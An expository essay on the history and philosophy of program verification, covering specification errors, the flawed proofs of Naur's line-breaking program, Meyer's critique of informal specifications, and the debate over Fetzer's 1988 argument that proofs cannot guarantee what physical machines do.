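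Sorting needs a program separate from its specification because running the specification directly would take too long. The specification can be turned into a procedure that tries every rearrangement of the input until one is in order, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements, and a machine that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. Maurer's program is not a fast way to sort, but for 20 numbers it goes round its loop fewer than 400 times, because the expression he used to show that it stops, 2U − I + 19, starts at 398 or less and falls on every turn. People still write the specification because they can see what it means, and the proof lets them rely on the faster program without having to see for themselves why it works.

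The question is harder to answer for the payroll of the French railway, with its 3,000 rates of pay, "one uphill, one downhill, and so on". The program does little more than look up a rate and multiply, so a full specification might be about as long as the program and look much like it. De Millo and colleagues thought this was common in real systems. They added that the specifications of any reasonable compiler or operating system fill volumes, and that nobody believes they are complete.

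Even so, a long specification can be easier to check than a program of the same length. A railway official who knows the pay agreements can go down a table of 3,000 rates line by line, which she could not do if programmers had scattered the rates through the code. An incomplete specification can also be useful. The rules "nobody receives the same month's wages twice" and "the payments add up to the sum that leaves the railway's account" take one line each, however many rates there are. A proof that the program never breaks either rule would exclude those two errors, though it would not reveal that somebody had typed in the wrong uphill rate.

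De Millo and colleagues headed one part of their article with P. J. Davis's remark that the program is the only complete description of what it will do. This is a good reason to want an incomplete specification, because one that left nothing out would be as hard to compare with what people want as the program itself.

### When the specification changes to fit the program

According to De Millo and colleagues, a proof that a program agrees with its specification "has value only if the specifications and the program are independently derived". They thought that small exercises meet this condition easily but real projects do not. When a program fails during design, somebody changes the program based on the specification, or changes the specification because of the failure. Either way, they argued, the two are no longer independent. They did not want to forbid such changes, and thought that only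 someone infatuated with formal logic would.

Suppose a company pays time and a half for every hour above 40 in a week, and the week runs from Monday to Sunday. A driver has already worked 36 hours when he starts an eight-hour shift at ten on Sunday night. The specification counts each hour in the week the driver works it, so the week ending that night has 38 hours and no overtime. The program counts the whole shift in the week it starts, which gives 44 hours, four of them at the higher rate. The attempt to prove the program correct therefore fails.

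The programmer can change the program so that it splits the shift at midnight. He does this with the specification in front of him, so the new program is not independent of it. This does no harm, because the specification hasn't changed, people have the same reasons to trust it, and the program now meets it.

He can instead change the specification so that a shift belongs to the week in which it starts. The new proof will be valid, but its value to the railway depends on why he made the change. If he asked the pay office and it found that the union agreement does treat shifts this way, the failed proof has revealed an error in the specification, and the revision corrects it. If he only wanted the program to pass the verifier, he has copied a bug into the specification, and the program will now pass with the bug still in it.

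So the condition is too strict. A proof can have value even when the same person has revised both the program and the specification many times, provided somebody checks the revised specification with the people who want the program. But independence helps catch mistakes. Suppose two people work separately from the same requirement and each misreads one clause in ten. They will both misread a given clause about one time in a hundred, and even then perhaps not in the same way, so comparing their work will expose most of their errors. Somebody who writes the specification by reading the program will copy its errors every time.

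Maurer did not really answer this point. He took the condition to deny the value of the mathematical part of verification, and replied that this part must still be done after people have satisfied themselves about the specification. That is true, but it does not address the case where somebody has altered the specification to fit the program.

### Rosser's question and Kreisel's answer

De Millo and colleagues open their article with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. Rosser was speaking to someone who had offered a precise definition of logical correctness and claimed that it matched Rosser's own vague feeling for it. He asked, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" He thought intuition had to be the final authority. The same question arises for anyone who claims that a specification matches what a customer wants.

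For logical correctness itself, though, the logician Georg Kreisel had already published a good answer in 1967. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reconstructs the method of his paper. Kreisel accepted that formal rigour does not extend to "the discovery or choice of formal rules nor of notions", but he believed that people can reason rigorously about informal notions. His best-known example concerns the notion of a valid argument. Philosophers now call this example a squeezing argument, a name that seems to come from Hartry Field.

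An argument is valid because of its form if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its names and predicates stand for. "Everybody loves somebody, so there is somebody whom everybody loves" is not valid. If "everybody" means all the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "loves" means "is less than", the premise is true because every number is less than some other number, but the conclusion is false because no number is greater than all the others.

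Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out Kreisel's reasoning for first-order logic, the standard formal logic of words such as "all", "some", "and" and "not":

1. If an argument has a derivation in a standard proof system, it is valid. Each rule of the system preserves truth, so a chain of them does too.
2. If an argument is valid, nobody can reinterpret it as being about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in such a way that its premises are true and its conclusion false. Such a reinterpretation would show that it was invalid, as it did for the argument about love.
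3. If no such reinterpretation exists, the argument has a derivation. This is a theorem, which comes out of the usual proof that the system is complete.

The informal notion of validity therefore lies between two precise ones: having a derivation and having no counterexample among the numbers. The theorem shows that these two cover exactly the same arguments, so the informal notion must cover exactly those arguments too.

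Only the third step is mathematics. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a 2016 thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, a contributor named Chow pointed out that anyone who wants a conclusion about the informal concept still has to assert some link between it and the precise concepts. Kreisel reduced this informal step to two claims that hardly anyone who understands them will dispute.

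Smith also corrects Field, who had presented Kreisel's argument as one about our raw intuitions of validity. Those intuitions are too unsettled to support it. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether "the cup contains some water, so it contains some H2O molecules" is valid. Kreisel's argument begins only after somebody has settled such questions, still in ordinary words. For most informal notions, no theorem shows that the bounds on either side coincide. "Tall", said of a man, lies somewhere between "over five foot" and "over seven foot", which are not equivalent.

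Proof checkers depend on the notion of a mechanical rule, which was also informal until Turing analysed it. According to Dean and Kurokawa, Kreisel found that analysis "quite convincing". Smith thinks a squeezing argument can support the analysis, as long as one starts from an already idealised notion of step-by-step calculation.

Something like Kreisel's argument works for sorting numbers. Any output that deserves to be called sorted must satisfy both clauses of the specification, and for a given list of numbers exactly one output does. So if there is a right answer at all, it is that output. The argument fails for a list of employees sorted by surname if two of them share a surname, because either could come first and somebody has to decide whether their order matters.

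A payroll consists largely of such decisions. Suppose three drivers share a bonus of 100 francs equally. The payments must be in whole centimes, add up to 100 francs, and differ by at most one centime. Two drivers then get 33.33 francs and one gets 33.34, but these conditions don't determine which one. The uphill rate is much less constrained. The railway and its staff agreed on it, and they could have agreed on a different one. Any principles that determined a driver's exact wage would have to include the agreed rates, and a list of those rates is already most of the specification.

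The payroll is in one respect easier to specify than logic, because the railway and its unions have the authority to decide who gets the odd centime, whereas nobody can settle by agreement which arguments are valid. But they may not notice that there is anything to decide until a driver starts a shift on a Sunday night.

### What programmers know and do not write down

Noticing such things takes people who know both the program and the work it is for. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that their knowledge always goes beyond the documents, including specifications. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of something if he can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part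 of the world each piece of it deals with and why they wrote it that way. They can also see how a new demand resembles things the program already does.

Naur based this on two cases. In one, group A had written a good compiler, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the annotated program and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask A for advice. Several times B proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though that structure already provided what was needed and the documentation discussed it at length. Members of A saw the problem instantly and suggested something simpler. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

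The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The maker's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated program and what they knew of the system, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had full documentation and guidance from the maker's staff, but they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders easily solved.

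Naur also observed that programmers can usually make a change in many different ways, "all correct", but that some fit the theory of the program and others are clumsy additions to it. If the specification covers only the program's output, all of them can be proved correct. The difference becomes apparent when the requirement changes again and somebody has to modify the code.

Naur went further and claimed that nobody could write the theory down even in principle. He thought that the theory depends on recognizing when one situation is like another, and that people can't reduce this to rules, just as they can't give rules for the likeness between two faces. His two cases don't establish this stronger claim. In one, group A had described the relevant facilities in writing, and group B had the description but did not see that it applied. When B asked, A answered in words. Naur complained that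 nobody had properly tested the programming methods then in fashion, but two cases, partly known to him at second hand, are not much of a test of his own view.

People can write down almost any particular thing they know about a railway's payroll, but a specification may still omit some of it because it didn't occur to them that it mattered. For example, a night shift from ten to six lasts nine hours when the clocks go back in autumn. A payroll clerk who has been through one such night will think of this, but a programmer who has only the written requirement may not.

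Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called recovering the theory from the documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to throw the old program away and start again. With a proof, anyone who had a proof checker could still confirm that the program meets its specification after the team was gone. But perhaps nobody could say why the specification puts a Sunday-night shift in one week and not the other, or whether the railway still wants it there.

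## A small program proved correct and found wrong again

In 1969, sixteen years before he described programming as theory building, Naur published a small program that breaks text into lines, with a proof that it worked. He used it in *Programming by action clusters* (Naur, 1969) to illustrate a design method in which the programmer turns the requirements into groups of statements and assembles the program from them. Other people then found errors in the program, proved a corrected version, found errors in that too, and rewrote the specification. By 1985, people were criticizing the rewritten specification as well.

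The input is a text whose words are separated by blanks or newlines. The program has to lay the text out in lines, breaking a line only where the input has a blank or a newline. It must fill each line as far as possible, but no line may have more than a fixed number of characters, which Naur called MAXPOS. These rules, written in ordinary English, were his only specification.

### How the program loses a word

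The program reads one character at a time and stores the letters of each word in a buffer, because it needs the whole word to determine whether it fits on the current line. A blank or newline in the input marks the end of the word. The program then prints a blank if the word fits, or starts a new line if it doesn't, prints the word, and empties the buffer.

Suppose MAXPOS is 10 and the input is "the long proof", with nothing after the final f. The words have three, four and five letters.

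1. The blank after "the" completes the first word. The program prints a blank and "the", which takes up four places.
2. The blank after "long" completes the second. Another blank and four letters bring the line to nine places.
3. The program stores "proof" in the buffer and waits for a blank or a newline, which never comes.

The program should print "the long" on one line and "proof" on the next. Instead, it prints a blank followed by "the long" and omits the last word.

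The blank at the start comes from a gap in Naur's argument. In *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976) examined his assertion that a blank or newline came just before the first letter in the buffer and that the program has not yet output this separator. The assertion is true for every word after the first, but it is true for the first word only if the text begins with a blank or newline, which the rules do not require. Ordinary text does not begin with either, so the program prints a separator that was not in the input.

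That extra blank can make the program break the second rule. With MAXPOS still at 10, "paper work" fits exactly on one line. But the extra blank pushes the last letter of "work" to the eleventh place, so the program moves the word to a second line. If the first word has ten letters, the line has no room for both the blank and the word, so the program starts a new line before printing anything.

### London's proof

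Ralph London corrected one error in the program and in 1971 published proofs of several properties of the result. Gerhart (1976) describes these proofs in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, a report for NASA that has the paper by Gerhart and Yelowitz as its appendix. London proved that the program used its variables consistently, that it never ran off the end of the buffer unless a word was too long, and that the buffer held only legitimate parts of words. He also proved that the program printed words correctly, with a blank or a line feed before each word after the first.

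London's program halted when there were no more characters to read, even if a word was still in the buffer, so it lost "proof" just as Naur's had. London had proved that any words the program printed came out properly, but not that it printed all of them. A program that halted at once without printing anything would have satisfied that part of the proof.

Gerhart and Yelowitz thought the loose wording of the task was probably to blame. London had no formal specification to prove the program against, so he had to decide which properties amounted to correctness, and he left one out. They also noted that his was one of the earliest published attempts to prove a realistic program. London advised being fairly confident in a program, perhaps from testing it, before trying to prove it correct. But a test might have missed this error, because an input device that always sent a newline at the end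 of the text would have hidden it.

### Seven errors and a new specification

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart defended testing by proving a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Many people then held that tests could reveal bugs but never rule them out. To use the theorem, though, a tester has to know when a test is reliable, which is hard to show. Goodenough and Gerhart also answered those who trusted only proofs by pointing to errors in programs that had already been proved correct. They found seven in Naur's program, from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of a later paper on that program.

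Some of the trouble came from Naur's rules, which leave unclear whether two blanks in a row end one word or two. London's proof allowed for words that were "possibly null", so it treated the gap between two blanks as an empty word. Suppose a line already holds ten letters, and the input continues with two blanks and "cat". The empty word does not fit, because the blank before it would be the eleventh character, so it goes on a new line. The program then prints a blank before "cat", so the new line begins with a blank. A program that treated the two blanks as one would begin the line with "cat", and the rules don't clearly exclude either result.

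Goodenough and Gerhart therefore wrote a longer specification to go with their replacement program. They wrote it with great care, but still in English, and called the job "an excellent example of the specification task". They eventually concluded, according to Gerhart and Yelowitz, that nobody could state the whole problem in English without some ambiguity or excessive length. Goodenough and Gerhart also had to publish a correction to a program in their own paper. *Correction to "Toward a theory of test data selection"* (1975) credits H. C. Lauer with noticing that three lines of the program were wrong. The mistakes were in punctuation and in the words that mark where a block of code begins and ends.

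### Meyer's objections

Bertrand Meyer, who later designed the programming language Eiffel, chose the 1975 specification as his target because its authors had been so careful. If a little problem stated with such care still had defects, he could blame the English language and not the writers. Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, listed seven "sins" of specifiers and found six of them in the text:

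- noise, or words that add no information
- silence about some feature of the problem
- overspecification, which describes a solution instead of the problem
- contradiction
- ambiguity
- forward reference, which uses a concept before defining it
- wishful thinking, which asks for something that nobody could realistically check

He treated "remorse", a condition added late, as a kind of noise. According to the blog summary, however, a late condition does carry information, so there are eight sins.

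The ambiguity Meyer found is a real defect. The 1975 specification required the output to match the input up to the point of an error but did not define that point. If MAXPOS is 10 and the input is "the specification", the second word has 13 letters and cannot fit on any line. Two programmers could easily handle this differently, with one program stopping after "the" and the other first printing "specificat" on the next line.

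His example of contradiction is weaker. The specification described the input as a stream of characters and later as a sequence of words, which are different mathematical objects. A reader of the blog summary replied that the input is a stream of characters but can be viewed as a sequence of words. That seems right if someone defines how to get the words from the characters.

The table sorts the main faults by what was wrong. The rows on long words and paragraphs follow from Naur's rules themselves.

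| Fault | Where it occurs | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The last word disappears if no blank or newline follows it | Naur's and London's programs | The program broke its specification |
| Extra blanks or line breaks at the start | Naur's program | The program broke its specification |
| No explicit provision for stopping | Naur's program | The specification was silent on how the text ends |
| Two blanks in a row may end one word or two | Naur's rules | The specification was ambiguous |
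| A word may be longer than MAXPOS | Naur's rules | The specification was silent on what to do |
| "The point of an error" has no definition | The 1975 specification | The specification was ambiguous |
| The text must end with a special character, a convention of certain systems | The 1975 specification | The specification demanded something that the task did not need |
| Paragraphs run together | Naur's rules | The specification demanded something that a user with paragraphs would not want |

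Paragraphs run together because the rules treat a newline in the input like a blank and then require full lines. A program that followed the rules would turn a six-paragraph letter into one block of text.

### What a formal version settles

Meyer then specified the problem with sets and relations. It takes only a few definitions to write a specification of this general kind. Let M be MAXPOS, and let W(s) be the sequence of words in a text s, where a word is an unbroken run of characters other than blanks and newlines, as long as possible. A text t is an acceptable output for the input s if:

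1. W(t) = W(s).
2. t has exactly one blank or newline between neighbouring words, and none anywhere else.
3. No line of t has more than M characters.
4. No text that satisfies conditions 1 to 3 has fewer newlines than t.

The first condition rules out the lost word, because the output "the long" has two words and the input had three. The second rules out the blank at the start. Two blanks in a row now have the same effect as one, since W does not depend on how many there are. If the input contains a word longer than M, no output is acceptable, because no text can satisfy both the first and third conditions. The specification's writer will discover this when trying to prove that an acceptable output always exists, and will have to decide what the program should do. Meyer thought that formal notation was useful largely because it leads people to ask questions they might never ask when writing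 prose.

But the fourth condition does not quite mean what Naur's second rule did. With M at 10, "this text runs" can go on two lines in two ways:

```
this text        this
runs             text runs
```

Both layouts have one newline, and no layout has fewer, so the specification accepts both. Naur wanted each line filled as far as possible, and the natural reading of that allows only the layout on the left. To require that layout, the fourth condition would have to forbid starting a line with a word that would have fitted on the previous line. A program that meets this stricter condition also uses the fewest lines, but a program proved against the weaker condition may still print "this" on a line by itself.

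The definition of W implicitly settles other questions. It ignores newlines in the input, so paragraphs still run together. It also ignores the number of blanks, so a column of figures lined up with spaces would collapse. A tab is neither a blank nor a newline, so two words with only a tab between them count as one. The formal version determines the result in each case, but somebody still has to notice that result and ask whether it is the one people want. Choosing these definitions is now part of the informal step from requirement to specification.

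Meyer used the formal text to write a short English description to accompany it, leaving special cases and fine points to the mathematics. Another reader of the blog summary thought this dangerous, because many people will ignore the mathematics and work from the English despite its ambiguities. In the line-breaking problem, for example, a programmer who reads "use as few lines as possible" and one who reads "fill each line" may both think they have understood the same specification.

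### Other published proofs

Gerhart and Yelowitz found similar problems in various papers and textbooks, many of them used to teach the new methods of programming. They listed four cases under specification errors, five under programs built by systematic refinement and four under proved programs. Naur's program appears under both of the last two headings, so there are 12 cases in all, and their table connects nine of these with proofs. They considered some of the cases debatable rather than definite errors. They had come across the cases in their ordinary reading, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often published proofs were wrong. It does show that referees and other readers let such errors through, and Gerhart and Yelowitz put any blame on those readers.

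One specification error was in a test for prime numbers that several authors had used to demonstrate automatic verification. The program was supposed to set J to 0 if A was prime and to 1 if it was not. The formal specification required that if J was 0, no number from 2 to A − 1 divided A, and that if J was 1, the number I divided A. The one-line program J := 2 satisfies both conditions, because J is then neither 0 nor 1.

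Gerhart had made a similar mistake in her own dissertation. She proved that a program produced magic squares, in which all the rows, columns and main diagonals have the same sum, but forgot to require that the squares contain the numbers from 1 to N². A square full of zeros met her specification. She and Yelowitz had heard of a professor who set the same incomplete problem as an exercise and was furious when a student handed in a program that produced only zeros.

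Proofs of sorting programs often use three facts about rearrangement: every list is a rearrangement of itself, swapping two items gives a rearrangement, and a rearrangement of a rearrangement is one too. These facts are valid steps in a proof, but they do not define rearrangement, because they are also true of "has the same total as". The lists (3,1,2) and (1,1,4) both add up to 6, but neither is a rearrangement of the other.

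To catch such errors, Gerhart and Yelowitz proposed the "absurd program test", which is to look for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, setting aside the solution one has in mind. If that program obviously does the wrong thing, the specification is inadequate. They also recommended trying the specification on particular cases, writing it a second way and proving that the two versions agree, and giving it to a critical reader who does not know the problem.

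In some of the proved programs, the error lay in a part that the proof had skipped. One program was meant to find prime numbers by repeatedly taking the smallest number left in a set and removing its multiples. The proof did not show that the routine for finding the smallest number returned the number itself, and the routine instead returned the number's position in the set. The first number, 2, was in position 0, so the program tried to remove its multiples by moving forward zero places at a time and never stopped. Tracing the first turn of the loop by hand was enough to expose the error. Gerhart and Yelowitz concluded that neither testing nor mathematical reasoning was sufficient and that programmers needed both.

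Another case came from a textbook passage meant to persuade readers that careful reasoning was a better guide to correctness than extensive testing. A program in the language PL/I searched a table of N entries for a key, and continued as long as the index I was at most N and entry I differed from the key. If the key was not in the table, I reached N + 1 and the first half of the condition became false. In logic, "A and B" is false whenever A is false, whatever B is, so the loop should have stopped. But when somebody ran the program on an IBM 370/168 in December 1975, all the PL/I compilers except the optimising one produced code that evaluated the second half as well. That code failed because it referred to entry N + 1, which did not exist.

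## Fetzer's 1988 argument about programs and machines

The textbook's reasoning about the PL/I search loop was valid, but the loop failed because most of the compilers produced code that did not treat "A and B" as logic does. James Fetzer argued in his September 1988 article *Program verification* that no program proof can rule out such failures, however carefully people check it.

In the abstract, Fetzer wrote that the idea of program verification seems to trade on an equivocation. He argued that deductive proof applies to an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not to a program, which is a causal model of that structure. He concluded that verification as a "generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was "not even a theoretical possibility". The claim is narrower than it looks, because a method can be useful without being completely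 reliable. Many of his readers missed the qualifications.

### The argument in five steps

1. A proof makes its conclusion certain, given its premises, only if every line is given at the outset or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule.
2. Proofs of this kind can settle the properties of abstract things, such as numbers and algorithms.
3. A program that a machine can run is not abstract. It helps to cause what the machine does.
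4. People can learn what a physical machine does only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.
5. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a machine runs a program.

Fetzer began by correcting the 1979 article, in which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that belief in a proof depends on its readers. According to Barwise, Fetzer thought they had confused proofs with proof sketches, which are what mathematicians usually publish. The social process helps mathematicians decide which sketches stand for real proofs. On this account, a 20,000-line verification can be a real proof even if nobody reads it, so Fetzer needed a different reason for rejecting verification.

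He found it in the third and fourth steps. *Philosophical Interests in Program Verification*, a student web page at Stanford, quotes his definition of a program as "a causal model of a logical structure". The algorithm is the logical structure, and nobody can run it, just as nobody can sit on the definition of a chair. A machine runs a program, which is stored in its memory as a physical pattern and causes it to behave in a particular way.

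Fetzer called a conclusive proof about abstract objects an absolute verification. A proof about a physical thing can only be a relative verification, which holds if certain assumptions about the world are true.

The loop that counts to ten illustrates the difference. The program x := 0; while x < 10 do x := x + 1 provably ends with x = 10. Suppose a machine keeps x in a cell of four bits, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the bit worth 4 is stuck at 1. When the machine stores 0, the cell holds 4. It then counts 5, 6 and 7 correctly, since that bit is 1 in all three numbers. When it adds 1 to 7 and stores the result, the stuck bit turns the 8 into 12. Because 12 is not less than 10, the loop stops with x = 12.

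The proof contains no mistake. It starts from Hoare's assignment axiom, by which x equals 0 after x := 0. This is true of the integer variables in the theory but false of the broken cell. For a physical machine, the proof shows only that the machine will stop with 10 if the cell always returns the last number stored in it and the adder and the comparison work. These conditions are environment assumptions, and nobody can establish them by reasoning about the text of the program. An engineer can find any bit that is currently stuck by writing 0000 to the cell and then 1111, reading it back each time, but a bit that passes this test may still stick later.

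Barwise reports that William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, in a letter to *Communications*, reduced Fetzer's article to three claims. The first is that verification aims to guarantee the performance of programs by mathematics. The second is that this is possible for algorithms but not for programs that a machine can execute. The third is that people have little to gain and much to lose by pursuing guarantees they can't have. Fetzer called the summary perfectly reasonable, as long as the first claim described what verifiers believed, openly or implicitly. Critics attacked all three claims.

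### Who had promised a guarantee

Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a reading list for a philosophy course, records 14 letters of reply in *Communications* during 1989. The angriest was *Editorial Process Verification*, from ten researchers, including Susan Gerhart, who had spent years collecting errors in published proofs, and Nancy Leveson, who studied software safety. They wrote that Fetzer had set up a straw man, because he could cite nobody who claimed that verification gave an absolute guarantee. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. The editor-in-chief, Peter Denning, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had been revised four times. He also explained that it had gone to the editor for social aspects of computing, although the magazine had another editor for dependable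 systems.

The ten had good evidence that verifiers knew the limits of their proofs. Charlie Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University, cited some of it while arguing with Fetzer on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. In the thread *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), which Fetzer began from an account named Philosophy Dept, Martin quoted a 1985 chapter by Donald Good, one of the ten. Good had warned that a program proved with his own system, Gypsy, might still misbehave because of a bad specification, a false lemma assumed without proof, or a fault in the compiler or hardware. He wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". A 1982 textbook had likewise explained that people can at best show that a program is correct for an abstract machine, which the hardware then has to implement properly.

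Fetzer replied to his ten critics that he had not attacked a straw man, because he was attacking Hoare's account of verification. He admitted that the phrase "conclusive absolute verification" might not appear in print, but said that the idea was in the work of Hoare and Dijkstra.

It is less clear whether Hoare held this view. In 1969 he forecast that confidence in a program would still be limited by the reliability of the electronics, which allows for the stuck bit. In 1986, however, he wrote that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions. Fetzer quoted this passage in his article but left out what followed. In a letter that Barwise printed in 1990, the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Hoare had gone on to call these statements philosophical and moral principles, and had added that "all the actual evidence is against them".

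Still, some computer scientists did hope to do without tests. Martin himself said that Hoare had written elsewhere that a proved program needs no further testing, a claim Martin called "folly". McCarthy said the goal of the whole subject was to eliminate testing on cases. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom *Communications* invited to put the controversy in perspective, told a story about a teacher who suggested that students need not test programs developed by a method meant to make them correct from the start. Ladkin (2019), rereading their article 30 years later, called the story an apt warning about overreach.

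Fetzer's target was real but smaller than his title implied. He wrote in 1990 that he had attacked Hoare's position and never the verification community. Martin answered that Fetzer could have made this much clearer, since many people had misunderstood him in the same way. A Usenet thread from that January contains one example. Decot (1990) had listed reasons why programmers did not prove their programs correct, and someone writing as Flame Bait replied that program provers were not available at any price, doubted that anybody could write one, and referred readers to Fetzer's article. Several provers already existed. McCarthy named two that had handled Lisp programs, and said that for some of these programs the checkable proofs were no harder to write than the programs themselves.

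### How wide the gap is

Barwise describes how Bevier, Smith and Young tried to narrow the gap between mathematics and machines by tracing it down to the circuits. An AND gate is a small circuit that should output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The corresponding Boolean function always does this, and a physical gate nearly always does. Bevier, Smith and Young thought the remaining gap was too small to matter. They argued that anyone who denied that we could learn anything about the gate from the function would also have to deny that we could learn anything about reality from mathematical models, which would make physical science impossible.

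Fetzer denied only that deduction could establish the relation between the gate and the function, and even a small gap between them requires an empirical assumption. But Bevier and colleagues rightly pointed out that a proof changes which assumption people have to make. If the proof extends down to the gates, someone who relies on a payroll program has to assume that the gates work, rather than that this particular program does. Every other program that has run on the same kind of chip has already tested that assumption.

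J Strother Moore, who helped to write one of the best-known provers, described the result of such a proof as a startling claim: "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer gleefully quoted this in a public debate in 1990, as if Moore had forgotten that the gates might not behave as modelled. But Moore's if-clause allowed for that, so he was claiming a relative verification in Fetzer's own sense. The claim is startling because so much lies between gates and a system. Martin applied the same reasoning to an engine: if the components behave as modelled, the engine will behave as predicted. He thought this was close to a tautology, but it is only if somebody has done the analysis properly, which is the hard part.

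McCarthy took the same practical view of hardware faults. Machines do sometimes fail, he wrote, but "we would be a lot better off" if this were the usual reason why programs failed to meet their specifications. He also listed errors in the machine's manual and in the compiler. Verifiers can address both by proving that the compiler translates correctly and that the hardware design matches the instructions in the manual. The compilers that broke the PL/I search loop had errors that a proof about compilers could have revealed. Fetzer's argument treats all such failures alike because they all occur in a physical system, but only some of them are impossible to address by proof.

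Several critics accepted Fetzer's distinction between programs and machines but disagreed about what to call the work that concerns machines. Bevier, Smith and Young called program verification a physical science whose goal was accurate prediction. Dobson and Randell held that people can falsify the hypothesis "this program will execute correctly" but can never prove it. They wrote that a proof shows that certain kinds of errors are impossible. They accused Fetzer of confusing the reasons why something is so with the usually weaker reasons that people have for believing it. The machine stops at 10 because of its circuits and the program loaded into it, and the proof only gives somebody a reason to expect that it will.

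This was fair to verification but did not refute Fetzer, who had said that proofs about physical machines were inconclusive. He later recommended the article to Martin. Dobson and Randell had also criticized advocates of verification for overselling their methods.

Barwise thought the defenders had been too quick to stop defending verification as mathematics and start defending it as science. He saw it as applied mathematics. People who apply mathematics either state axioms that are roughly true of the world or build a mathematical model that roughly fits it, then prove theorems from there. The theorems apply to the world only if the axioms are true or the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that. People use geometry despite this limitation. He argued that models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and understand them well.

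Barwise was right that the defenders stood to lose something. Unlike a set of tests, the theorem about the counting loop leaves only one thing uncertain: whether the machine fits the model. If we have good reason to think it does, we have reason to believe the result for every starting value.

According to Barwise, people on both sides forgot the difference between a thing and a mathematical model of it, an error he called the Fallacy of Identification. A mathematician can safely treat the two as one while working on a proof, but has to separate them again afterwards. The literature on verification often left it unclear whether its theorems were about computers or about models of computers. When Fetzer forced verifiers to choose, they said the theorems were about computers.

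Fetzer distinguished computers from their mathematical models, but Barwise pointed out that he failed to do the same for proofs. A sequence of formulas in an artificial language is a logician's model of a proof, and people had been proving theorems for thousands of years before logicians devised it. Kreisel had observed that 99 per cent of mathematicians do not know the rules of even one formal system, yet still give correct proofs. Barwise's example of what the model leaves out is the practice of proving one case and stating that the others follow by symmetry. He knew of no formal system with a general rule that allowed this.

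The point about proofs is good, but it barely weakens Fetzer's case. A verifier who has no rule for symmetry can write out the other cases in full, which makes the proof longer. And if informal proofs count as real ones, they are still about abstract things.

Other critics focused on the ambiguity of the word "program", on which the charge of equivocation depends. Barwise pointed out that it can mean an abstract text, which thousands of machines may hold at once, or one physical copy of that text. Proofs of correctness are about the text, but only the copy causes anything. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "code" for an executable artifact that creates signals on a device and "program" for a mathematical object with an exact meaning. He uses this distinction to rebut the claim that verification is impossible. Under these definitions, a program can be verified, but whether the code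 will behave like the program is still an empirical question.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares program proofs with theorems in physics. Newton proved propositions from his laws of motion, and engineers used them to land people on the moon, although the laws fail for electrons and black holes. Nobody can prove that nature will continue to behave lawfully. In Bertrand Russell's example, a chicken expects food from the man who has always fed it, but one day he wrings its neck. Paulson adds that programmers often make assumptions they know are false, such as that the compiler and operating system have no faults and that the chip will not overheat. Somebody has to deal with each assumption, though not necessarily by proof.

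Paulson offers E = mc² as a theorem with dramatic effects in the real world. Fetzer could have accepted the example. The equation is deduced from assumptions about light and motion, and physicists trust it because experiments support it. It is therefore a relative verification, and it shows that such a verification can still deserve great confidence.

### Two attempts at a quick refutation

Ladkin thought he could refute Fetzer's argument in a few lines with the specification TRUE, which every program meets. He complained that the argument left out specifications. When he wrote the idea up for a journal in the 1990s, John Dobson reviewed it and did not like it. In 2019 Ladkin still did not understand what people thought was wrong with it.

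A program verified against the specification TRUE is a valid counterexample to "no program can be verified". The proof needs no assumption about the machine because nothing the machine does can violate TRUE. Fetzer's argument begins to apply when a specification excludes something that a physical machine might do, such as stopping with 12 in a particular memory cell, because the proof then has to assume that the machine will not do it. Every specification that is useful in practice excludes some such behavior.

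The other quick answer is that Fetzer's argument refutes itself. His readers have to check his deductive reasoning with their brains, which are physical systems that sometimes fail. If this makes deduction about programs worthless, it ought to make his own deduction worthless too. The objection would succeed against somebody who thought that only certainty was worth having, but Fetzer did not need his readers to be certain they had followed him correctly. He does have to accept that verifiers don't need certainty either, and that a fallible check of a proof can give good reason to believe its conclusion.

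### VIPER and verified hardware

The ten had complained in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer seemed unaware of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and computer hardware. Fetzer answered that these were all physical things, so nobody could verify them absolutely, and that the ten had not understood him. The two sides were using "hardware" in different senses. Researchers who verify hardware compare two descriptions of it, for example one of what each instruction should do and one of the circuit that carries it out. They can prove that the two descriptions agree even if nobody has ever made the chip.

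The ten gave a Cambridge report by Avra Cohn, *Correctness Properties of the Viper Block Model: The Second Level*, as their current technical reference. Cohn had worked on VIPER, a British microprocessor designed for safety-critical uses. As the title indicates, the report's theorems concerned a model of the processor at one of several levels of detail.

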